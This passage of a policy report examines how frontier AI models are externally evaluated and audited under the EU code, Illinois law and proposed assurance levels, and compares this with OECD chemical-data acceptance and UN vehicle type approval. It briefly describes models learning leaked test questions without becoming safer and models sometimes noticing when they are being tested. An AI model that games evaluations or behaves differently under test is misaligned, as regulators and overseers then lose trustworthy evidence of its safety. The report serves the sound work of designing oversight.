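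Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way, and a Hiroshima report would not be enough.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers and can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

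### How developers used outside testers in 2025

The Future of Life Institute used company documents and survey answers to compare eight developers' use of external testers for one leading model each. Five reported some external testing. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though a company may have used testers without disclosing it.

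OpenAI gave the most detail, naming nine outside testers for GPT-5, including METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. None had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, though the code suggests four. They finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. One of the nine was Microsoft's red team, which would fail most definitions of independence because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

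Google DeepMind did not name its testers. The longest any of them had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks. They could only send queries to the model and read its answers, with the safety filters off. Google DeepMind's own staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. xAI did not name its testers either, but it gave at least one of them more than five weeks of access and offered a version of Grok 4 without safety training.

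On paper, the Chinese developer Z.ai offered testers some of the best terms. They could use a version of GLM-4.6 without safety training, send as many queries as they liked and publish after release without the company's approval. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could review and redact at least some of their testers' findings. But the only tester Z.ai named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry. Whether it counts as independent depends on whether evaluators must be independent of governments as well as developers.

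### What makes an evaluator qualified and independent

In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring external evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, evaluators should understand the risk in question and know how to test models for it. A virologist who has never tested a model would therefore need a colleague who has. Evaluators should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

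The participants gave positive feedback but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office had selected them largely for their experience with evaluations, so some were presumably commenting on rules that would apply to them. The AI Office describes its report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

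Financial independence is hard to define because evaluators have so few customers. If an evaluator gets all its income from five developers, at least one of them must supply 20% or more. A rule that no developer may supply over 10% would disqualify this evaluator unless it found other money, such as government contracts or donations. Donors can have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, for allowing donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

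Bak-Coleman also finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore negotiate a much better-paid job with the developer while testing its model. Rules about money also wouldn't stop an evaluator from softening a report to keep access to the developer's models. A regulator could reduce that temptation by choosing the evaluator itself.

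The AI Office's next workshop, in January 2027, is about "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Several heads of AI companies have called for this. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make the evaluators' pay depend on the findings.

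Open questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for the January workshop include who should grade embedded evaluators, how to credit their confidential work, what they may publish, and when a developer may delay or redact their publications. The workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods, during which someone who has left a developer could not evaluate it. The July workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission itself may appoint, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for that event. The EU could therefore end up with one set of criteria for evaluators whom developers hire and another for its own.

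### Reporting laws and the Illinois audit

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

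Only Illinois requires an outside audit, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Most of the act takes effect in 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028.

The auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which include following its own framework. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report covers compliance, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish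 a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and explain the redactions.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The law does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services or taking a job there afterwards. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the qualifications after several parties, including Anthropic, raised concerns. The law will presumably require Anthropic to hire an auditor.

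No Illinois agency accredits the auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but accountants wrote those mainly for financial statements. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets competence rules for bodies that audit AI management systems, could fill part of the gap. Illinois also has until 2028, and a legal duty to buy audits gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people.

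A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the state attorney general can bring a case. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the higher penalty would be $3 million, or 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. Bad publicity from the auditor's report could therefore matter more than the penalty.

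### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that do not host a developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

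Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Some governments have created bodies to test models, but almost none can act on what they find. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample, so the situation may change.

These countries might benefit from EU evaluations without writing similar laws. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. In the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give its full safety documents only to European customers, because a second set of paperwork costs little. In the second, the EU code's safety measures protect customers everywhere, because they apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. Both could be true. If a developer added a safeguard after a European evaluation,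 Kenyan users could get the safer model while the evaluator's findings were shared only within the EU. A Kenyan regulator would then have no evidence to show whether the model was safe enough.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Regulators who receive a report need to know how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. The paper uses "audit" broadly to include testing models as well as checking a company's claims and practices.

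| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, over a limited period | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less on the company's word | How well the company manages risks as a whole, as well as how its systems perform | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
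| AAL-3 | Evidence from across the company, with few assumptions left unchecked | Much the same with greater confidence, though a serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to write malware. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the version the developer provides and find the claim true. If the developer sells a different version, the auditor may never know. An AAL-2 auditor might also read internal test results and interview the staff who chose which version to release, which would make a discrepancy harder to hide. An AAL-3 auditor would check even more of the company's statements. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need reliable ways to confirm which model customers are using and that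 the records are genuine.

The higher levels are therefore partly goals for research. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI. They also want audit findings to lapse when the underlying facts change, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Several of these colleagues work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo, which could gain from a bigger market for audits. But they rate the best current work at the lowest of four levels, which does little to promote it.

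### One developer under three sets of rules

A hypothetical American developer with $10 billion in revenue signs the EU code, plans to release a new model in Europe and Illinois in 2028, and volunteers for an AAL-2 audit.

| | EU code | Illinois law | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before release, unless an exception applies | Every year | Periodically, and after major changes or incidents |
| Main subject | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards | The developer's compliance with the law and its own framework | The developer's systems, practices and claims |
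| Access | The model, sometimes including its internal workings | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Non-public material, such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews |
| Independence | Criteria still under development | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and cooling-off periods |
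| Publication | A summary of the developer's risk assessment | The auditor's report, with redactions | A report or summary that states the level of assurance |

The three assessors could reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. Suppose the developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The new model solves 35% in the developer's own test, so the developer leaves the safeguards out. The EU evaluators use better tools, allow more attempts and find that the model solves 50%. The Illinois auditor might still find substantial compliance, because the developer ran the test it had promised and applied its own threshold. An AAL-2 auditor would have reason to ask why the developer's test was so much weaker, and whether its staff knew this.

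The Illinois audit could catch something the EU evaluators missed. If managers had overruled the safety team and released a different model early, the minutes of their meetings might show it, but no test of that model would. Neither regulator could therefore sensibly accept the other's report as a full replacement.

The thresholds also differ. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU rules but not the Illinois law. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but earned only $100 million would need external evaluators under the EU code but no auditor in Illinois.

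### A common definition of a qualified assessor

An international definition could adopt the EU's rule that an assessor needs expertise in both the particular risk and the testing of models. Illinois has the simplest rules on money, which any country could copy. They prohibit a financial interest on either side and any fee that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods in both directions and standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Each report could also state its assurance level, so that a foreign regulator could see how much the assessor had taken on trust.

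A single licence for all assessors would not work well, because a laboratory that is excellent at testing models for biological risks may know little about auditing a company's management. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with different tiers and specialities. They also want an oversight body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation, similar to the American board that inspects auditors of listed companies. Illinois has no such body for AI auditors, and the EU has not decided who would grade embedded evaluators.

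Governments would find it harder to agree on political independence. The AI Office's criteria concern the developer's influence, so a government institute could meet them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence". On a strict reading, that would exclude the Chinese academy that tested Z.ai's model. It might also exclude CAISI, the American institute, which has promised to advocate for US interests in its international work. Excluding both would lose two bodies with unusual access to leading developers. The UN would be unlikely to agree to a definition that excluded only the Chinese academy. It might be better to admit government institutes but require them to disclose who can give them instructions, and to let each country decide whether an institute is independent enough.

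Strict criteria could also lead to fewer external evaluations. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for a developer, so a long cooling-off period would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Under the EU code, a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, and stricter criteria would make that exception easier to claim. With a public register of qualified evaluators, the AI Office could check whether any had been available.

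Other governments would not necessarily have to accept an assessor's report, even if the assessor met the common definition. Illinois lets a developer comply through equivalent federal rules if the state designates them, but has no such provision for foreign rules. An assessment firm that qualified in both the EU and Illinois could use the same staff and some of the same evidence, but under the current rules the developer would still need a separate assessment for each.

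## Chemical safety testing: the OECD system of mutual acceptance of data

Chemical companies used to face much the same problem as an AI developer that needs a separate assessment in each place it sells. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed methods and rules. According to the OECD, this system of Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) now covers its 38 members and seven other countries. They share test results but make their own decisions about each product.

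### Repeated tests and invented data

The OECD began working on chemicals in 1971, at first on a few known hazards such as mercury. By the mid-1970s, thousands of new chemical products were reaching the world market every year, and member countries decided to develop common ways of testing them before sale. Otherwise, two countries might require slightly different versions of the same study, and a company that wanted to sell in both would have to pay for both versions. The OECD estimates that testing one new pesticide ingredient for its effects on health and the environment costs about €21.5 million. Repeat studies also use more laboratory animals, and the second regulator often learns little new from them.

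Regulators also discovered that some of their data was false. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States and had run about 22,000 toxicology studies. Its staff made up body weights for rats and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. In 1976 American officials noticed inconsistent data in one study and began to look at others. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had registered some pesticides on the basis of IBT's falsified data, and that many of these products then needed lengthy retesting (EPA, 1983). In October 1983 a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government. One of them had worked for Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, before and after running IBT's rat studies.

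Somebody had to compare IBT's reports with the laboratory's own records to find the fraud. Better test methods would not have exposed it, because the reports looked rigorous. According to OECD (2015), cases like this led OECD governments to agree on rules for how laboratories work.

### Test methods, laboratory rules and inspections

The more than 160 OECD Test Guidelines describe how to test chemicals for properties such as toxicity to people, harm to fish and how quickly they break down in soil. A guideline for a feeding study, for example, covers the number of animals, the doses and the organs to examine. One or more governments usually lead the drafting of a guideline, often starting from a national method they already use. Experts from governments, universities and industry comment on the draft, and members adopt the text by consensus. Each government decides for itself which tests a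 company has to carry out.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules on how a laboratory plans, runs and records a study. It would have made IBT's methods much harder to hide:

- One named person, the study director, approves a written plan before the study starts and signs the final report.
- Staff sign or initial and date their entries as they record data. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original visible and give a reason.
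- Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study inspect the work and compare the report with the raw data.
- The laboratory records the batch and purity of the chemical and, except in short studies, keeps a sample.
- An archive holds the plan, raw data, samples and report, so an inspector can check the study long after it has ended.

The quality assurance staff work for the laboratory, so governments also send their own inspectors. Each country's monitoring authority visits laboratories, interviews staff and picks studies to audit against the raw data. Inspectors must not have a financial interest in the laboratory or in the companies that pay for its studies. If they find serious violations, the authority can recommend that regulators reject a study, remove the laboratory from the programme or go to court, according to the OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures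 for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995).

Normally once every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries review a country's inspection programme and watch a laboratory inspection from start to finish. They report to an OECD working group, which considers whether the programme meets the rules.

### What the Council Decisions require

Three acts of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, give the system its legal force.

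| Year | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Members must accept data from another member's laboratory if it followed the Test Guidelines and GLP |
| 1989 | Members where such testing takes place must inspect laboratories and audit studies. They must also recognise other members' assurances that a study followed GLP, and answer justified questions about their own laboratories |
| 1997 | Non-members that want to join must follow a set procedure, and take on the duties of the 1981 and 1989 acts |

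The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) obliges members to accept data but only recommends that they use the Test Guidelines and GLP in their own testing. For eight years, members had to accept foreign data but were not required to inspect the laboratories that produced it. The 1989 act closed this gap by requiring members to accept data only from countries that had set up monitoring authorities, as the Government of Canada explains.

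### One study and two regulators

Suppose a Brazilian company develops a weedkiller and hires an Indian laboratory to test it. The study director signs a plan based on the relevant Test Guideline. The laboratory divides 80 rats into four groups and, for 90 days, feeds three groups different doses of the weedkiller and the fourth none. The rats show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but have liver damage at the next higher dose. The quality assurance staff compare the report with the raw data and attach a signed statement.

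The company sends the report to regulators in Canada and Japan. Under the OECD's conditions, they must accept it if the laboratory followed the Test Guideline and GLP, the Indian authority has inspected the laboratory, and India's inspection programme has passed its OECD evaluation. Neither regulator can then ask for the study to be repeated. If the Japanese regulator had good reason to doubt the data, it could ask the Indian authority to audit the study, and a Japanese inspector could attend.

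But the two regulators can still disagree about the weedkiller. Regulators commonly divide the highest dose that is harmless to rats by a safety factor, since people may be more sensitive. Suppose Canada divides by 100 and sets a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, while Japan divides by 300 because it is more worried about the liver damage, and sets a limit of about 0.03. If the people most exposed would take in 0.05, Canada can approve the product and Japan can refuse it on the same evidence. Japan could also ask for further information, such as a study of fish in rice paddies. The OECD's slogan is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", which means that governments have to accept the data for assessment but don't have to accept the product itself.

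### How the OECD estimates the savings

The OECD estimates that mutual acceptance of data saves governments and industry a net total of about €309 million a year. In 2018 it surveyed governments and the makers of pesticides, industrial chemicals and biocides (such as disinfectants). It estimated from the industry surveys that, without common rules, a second country would reject 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides because of differing methods. Companies would then have to repeat those tests.

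Avoiding these repeat tests saves about €314 million a year, two-thirds of it on pesticides. Common formats for pesticide paperwork save another €4 million. The OECD subtracts about €8 million from these savings for staff, travel and meetings. It also estimates that tests on new industrial chemicals use almost 33,000 fewer animals a year.

The total depends heavily on the 30% and 35% figures. These are estimates of what would happen without MAD, which nobody can observe, and they come from companies that benefit from the system. The OECD is also assessing its own programme. If regulators would have rejected only half as much data, the net saving would be roughly €150 million, still many times the programme's €8 million cost. But the estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out medicines and the sales that companies would lose while waiting for repeat tests.

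### Who takes part and who stays outside

Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are full participants without being OECD members. The OECD explains that a non-member starts as a provisional participant. It must accept data from the full participants, but they do not have to accept its data until its inspection programme has passed an OECD evaluation. During this period, its officials can attend training courses and observe evaluations in other countries. This gives the government help in building an inspection programme and a good reason to finish it.

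OECD membership alone does not oblige other countries to accept a member's data. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data* lists no successful evaluation for several members, including Chile, Colombia, Iceland and Luxembourg, so other countries may refuse their data even though they must accept foreign data. Acceptance can also depend on the type of product. Argentina's full status covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries do not have to accept its data on cosmetics.

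China, the world's largest producer of chemicals, is not on the OECD's list of participants. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported on Chinese talks about joining when the OECD still had 34 members, more than ten years ago. In an older article, ChemLinked, a trade news service, reported that OECD countries refused much of the Chinese laboratory data that companies submitted to register pesticides. Individual laboratories can seek recognition from other countries. Medicilon, a Chinese testing company, has announced that it obtained GLP recognition from Hungary, but other countries can still refuse its data because the duty to accept covers only data produced in participating countries.

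Indonesia may be closer to joining. In 2026 its officials discussed MAD and GLP with the OECD as part of its membership application, according to RRI's *Indonesia Refines Chemical Management Framework in OECD Accession Process*.

### Slow guidelines, academic studies and paid laboratories

The Test Guidelines can lag behind the science because members have to agree on every change. Between April 1989 and the end of 1994 the Council amended them only once. Updates have since become much more frequent, and in 2018 the Council let the chemicals committee make them itself. But the OECD accepts that consensus may take longer as the science becomes more complex and more countries take part. Governments can use results from a new method, such as a test on cell cultures instead of animals, before it has a guideline. However, a company that relies on such a method has no guarantee that every country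 will accept the results, so it has a reason to stay with the older test.

Academic studies often fall outside the guarantee as well. University researchers may use new methods, and many cannot afford the separate quality assurance staff and archives that GLP requires. If a university team found that the Brazilian weedkiller harmed rats at a fifth of the dose the Indian laboratory found harmless, Canada would still have to accept the Indian study but could disregard the university's. The OECD replies that governments should look for the best scientific evidence and may use any study they consider valid, whether or not it followed GLP. The rules do allow this, but a regulator short of time will probably find it easier to rely on the GLP study.

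Critics also object that industry pays for the tests on its own products. A company can choose the laboratory or even use its own. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, sees this as a conflict of interest that biases both the studies and their interpretation. It argues that governments should have set up an independent system after the frauds at two American firms, IBT and, in the 1990s, Craven Laboratories. Instead, governments promoted GLP, which does not guarantee that a study is scientifically good.

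GLP makes invented data easier to detect, but it offers less protection against a company that interprets ambiguous results in its own favour. Industry payment is hard to avoid, because taxpayers would otherwise have to pay €21.5 million for each new pesticide ingredient. A government could collect the money from the company and choose the laboratory itself. But under MAD it would still have to accept foreign studies from laboratories that companies had chosen, so it could not fully solve the problem alone.

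Inspections can be too rare to deter fraud. GAO, which audits the US government, found that the EPA inspected few of the laboratories that test pesticides between fiscal years 2009 and 2013. It recommended that the EPA consider charging for inspections, and that the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration share information about planned inspections. Countries must accept data regardless of how recently the laboratory was inspected, so infrequent inspections in one country can affect regulators in others.

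### A version for AI evaluations

Governments could build a similar system for AI evaluations, starting with the methods that the network of government institutes has tried in its joint tests.

| Question | Chemicals | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | OECD members, by consensus | Participating governments agree on the method, and their institutes supply the test tasks |
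| Who does the assessing? | Any laboratory that passes inspection, including the company's own | Laboratories that pass inspection and are independent of the developer |
| Who checks the assessors? | National inspectors, whom other countries evaluate about every ten years | The same, but with an evaluation every two or three years |
| Who must accept the result? | All participating countries | All participating countries, for the version tested |
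| What follows failure? | A laboratory can lose its status, other countries can refuse data from a country that has not passed its evaluation, and each government decides whether to ban the product | The same |

GLP would need the fewest changes, because it concerns how people work and keep records, whatever they are testing. Before an AI evaluation, a named person would sign a plan stating the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and what counts as a pass. The laboratory would keep logs of every prompt, answer and action. Someone who had not worked on the evaluation would check the report against these logs.

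Such records would expose selective reporting, the AI equivalent of replacing rats that die during a chemical study. If a model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test on any one run, a laboratory that wants to please the developer could run the test five times and report only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With a signed plan and complete logs, an inspector could find the four unreported runs.

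The laboratory would also have to identify the model, just as it now records a chemical's batch. It could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. This would be harder with a closed model that runs on the developer's servers, because the laboratory would have to calculate the fingerprint there or trust the developer's word.

Laboratory inspection should also work for AI, although governments would need inspectors who understand the technology. Inspectors of chemical laboratories already handle trade secrets, so confidentiality is no reason to rule out inspections. An authority might approve a laboratory for hacking tests but not for biological ones, just as Argentina's status in the chemical system covers pesticides but not cosmetics. Governments would need to add a rule on independence from the start. If they copied the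 chemical system exactly, a developer's own laboratory could qualify, and other countries would have to accept its tests as readily as an outside assessor's.

The separation of data from decisions is probably the most useful feature to copy for acceptance. In the example of countries A, B and C, B could no longer ask for A's hacking test to be repeated, but could set a stricter limit on what the model may do. C could add a test in its own language. If C had no assessors, it could start as a provisional participant and train inspectors while it used other countries' results. The US government might find this easier to support than an international body that decides which models are safe, because the US would keep all its power over American developers. The OECD could also invite non-members to join the system without offering them OECD membership, though China's long absence from the chemical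 system suggests that it might not accept.

### Leaked tests and changing models

Test Guidelines for chemicals are free to read online. Publishing them does not compromise the tests, because a chemical affects a rat's liver the same way whether or not the method is public. But an AI developer may train its next model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 20% of a set of questions. If 30% of the questions leak and the next version learns to refuse those but is otherwise no safer, its measured failure rate falls to 14% (0.7 × 20%), which a regulator could easily mistake for a general improvement in safety.

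Governments could publish the method and keep the questions secret. The institutes would give approved laboratories a fresh selection for each evaluation and regularly retire old questions. Secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to spot badly written questions, so the institutes might publish each set after retiring it. Even when models have not seen the questions before, they can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

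AI models also change much faster than chemicals. The molecule in the weedkiller will be the same in twenty years, so regulators can keep using the 90-day study. A developer that updates its model four times a year would replace the tested version at about the time a 90-day study ended. Other countries should therefore have to accept a result only for the version with the recorded fingerprint. After a small update, the laboratory might repeat a random quarter of the tasks, and repeat the full evaluation only if the results had changed. Vehicle regulators have a similar problem when a manufacturer changes the software in an approved car.

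A model's fingerprint would not reveal every important change. It would stay the same, for example, if a hospital gave the model access to its prescription system. The hospital's regulator would still need to have the whole system tested, even if it had accepted results from abroad.

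## Vehicle approval: UN regulations and automated driving

Many of the governments that share chemical data also accept one another's vehicle approvals, though each still decides for itself which chemical products to allow. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a car whose brakes Japan has approved can be sold in Germany without another brake test. The forum that runs this agreement has since written rules for self-driving cars, which the United States and China both helped draft.

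### Two agreements

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Any UN member can take part and join its agreements, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019). Only governments vote, but carmakers and campaigners can make proposals. In May 2026, for instance, a group called Sentient Futures asked the forum's experts to count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs' online record of the forum's documents.

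The 1958 agreement mostly works through type approval. After tests, a government authority declares that a type of vehicle or part meets a UN Regulation, and the manufacturer then certifies that every vehicle or part it sells under that approval is identical to the approved type. Each country chooses which regulations to apply and must accept approvals that other countries grant under those regulations. A country can stop applying a regulation with a year's notice.

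American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them afterwards. A second agreement, from 1998, allows countries with different systems to share technical rules without accepting one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement.

| Question | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Member governments, by a four-fifths vote | Member governments, by consensus |
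| Who does the assessing? | An approval authority, or a testing body that it designates | Whoever national law names, including the manufacturer |
| Who checks the assessors? | Each country, under common rules | Each country decides |
| Who must accept the result? | Every country that applies the regulation | Nobody |
| What follows failure? | The approving country must get the fault fixed or withdraw the approval, and others can ban sales in the meantime | Whatever national law provides |

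### One approval, from Japan to Germany

A hypothetical Japanese carmaker applies to the Japanese authority for approval of a new car's brakes. The authority sends the car to a technical service, a laboratory it has designated to run tests. Under the UN Regulation on car brakes, the car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The authority also checks that the factory can keep making identical brakes. It then grants approval, and the carmaker marks the car with an E in a circle and the number 43, which stands for Japan.

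Under the agreement, Germany must now accept the brakes "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking" (United Nations, 2016), but it can ask Japan for the information behind the decision. A country can also accept approvals without granting any, as Australia does, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This could suit country C in the earlier example, which had no assessors.

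If German officials later buy one of the cars and find that it needs 80 metres to stop, they tell the Japanese authority, which must inform the other countries and have the fault corrected. Germany can ban sales while it waits. If the company has not fixed the brakes within three months, Japan must suspend or withdraw the approval, though it can allow up to three more months if no other country objects. The limit is six months for faults in the paperwork.

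Germany therefore keeps some control over its own market, but it must find a fault first. It cannot reject the brakes just because it would have preferred a 60-metre limit.

### Cybersecurity, updates and lane keeping

In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. Both require an assessment of the manufacturer as well as the car, since testing a car's brakes reveals little about whether a hacker could disable them. An authority or technical service audits the manufacturer's procedures for managing the risks, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then show that it has applied those procedures to each type of car.

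These audits resemble those for the ISO certificate on AI management, but a company that fails them cannot get its cars approved. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not meet the cybersecurity rules.

Regulation 156 also applies to updates to cars that an authority has already approved. The manufacturer must determine whether an update affects anything covered by the approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. Otherwise, it can release the update after recording its reasoning. The approved software has an identification number that an inspector can look up, much like the fingerprint proposed above for AI models.

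The forum adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, at the same time. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over when asked. The first version applied only up to 60 km/h, and the forum later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Some of its tests are precise enough for an assessor to set up on a track and see whether the car passes. When another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared after a short delay. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 40 km/h, v is 5.6 and the threshold is about 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement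 has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

Regulators could not write a formula for every situation on a city street. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving systems, one under each agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on its text, all in favour, and that the United States and China were among 13 countries that voted for the text under the 1998 agreement.

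Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 Agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object. The EU casts its member states' votes, so it could block the regulation alone, but it has supported the text throughout.

The 1998 version is a template that each country can turn into its own law. Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that China had drafted a mandatory national standard by June and was waiting for its approval. The standard will have more detailed requirements than the global text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United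 States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its own rules. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, the United States is expected to consider the text and to notify the forum in writing if it cannot adopt it.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over. Sidley describes the main requirements in the draft:

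1. A safety management system. The manufacturer manages safety from development until after the cars are in use, with periodic independent audits by insiders and outsiders.

2. A safety case. This is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It depends on the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, such as the types of road, speeds and weather.

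3. Simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, and authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

4. Monitoring in use. The car records safety data, and the manufacturer investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities.

In a safety case, a company might claim that its robotaxi can detect pedestrians on wet streets at night, and support the claim with 10,000 simulated crossings, 200 track runs and several months on the road with a safety driver. It would also have to argue that the simulations are realistic, perhaps by showing that they predicted the track results. An assessor could then repeat some of the simulated crossings with a dummy. If the car detected the dummy much later than the simulation predicted, the other simulated results would also be in doubt.

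The texts set no overall pass mark, and a purely statistical one would be very hard to apply before sale. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an automated car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A major software update could make much of that evidence out of date.

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government proposes to judge this by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government also reports that the Dutch authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, is considering comparing the system with drivers good enough to start training as driving examiners. Draft guidance lets manufacturers explain how they have applied the concept and does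 not favour any one approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

That flexibility is useful while the technology is changing, but it complicates mutual recognition. Two authorities could interpret "competent and careful" differently, and other countries that apply the regulation would have to accept approvals from both. The forum plans to review the provisions on mutual recognition, among many other subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

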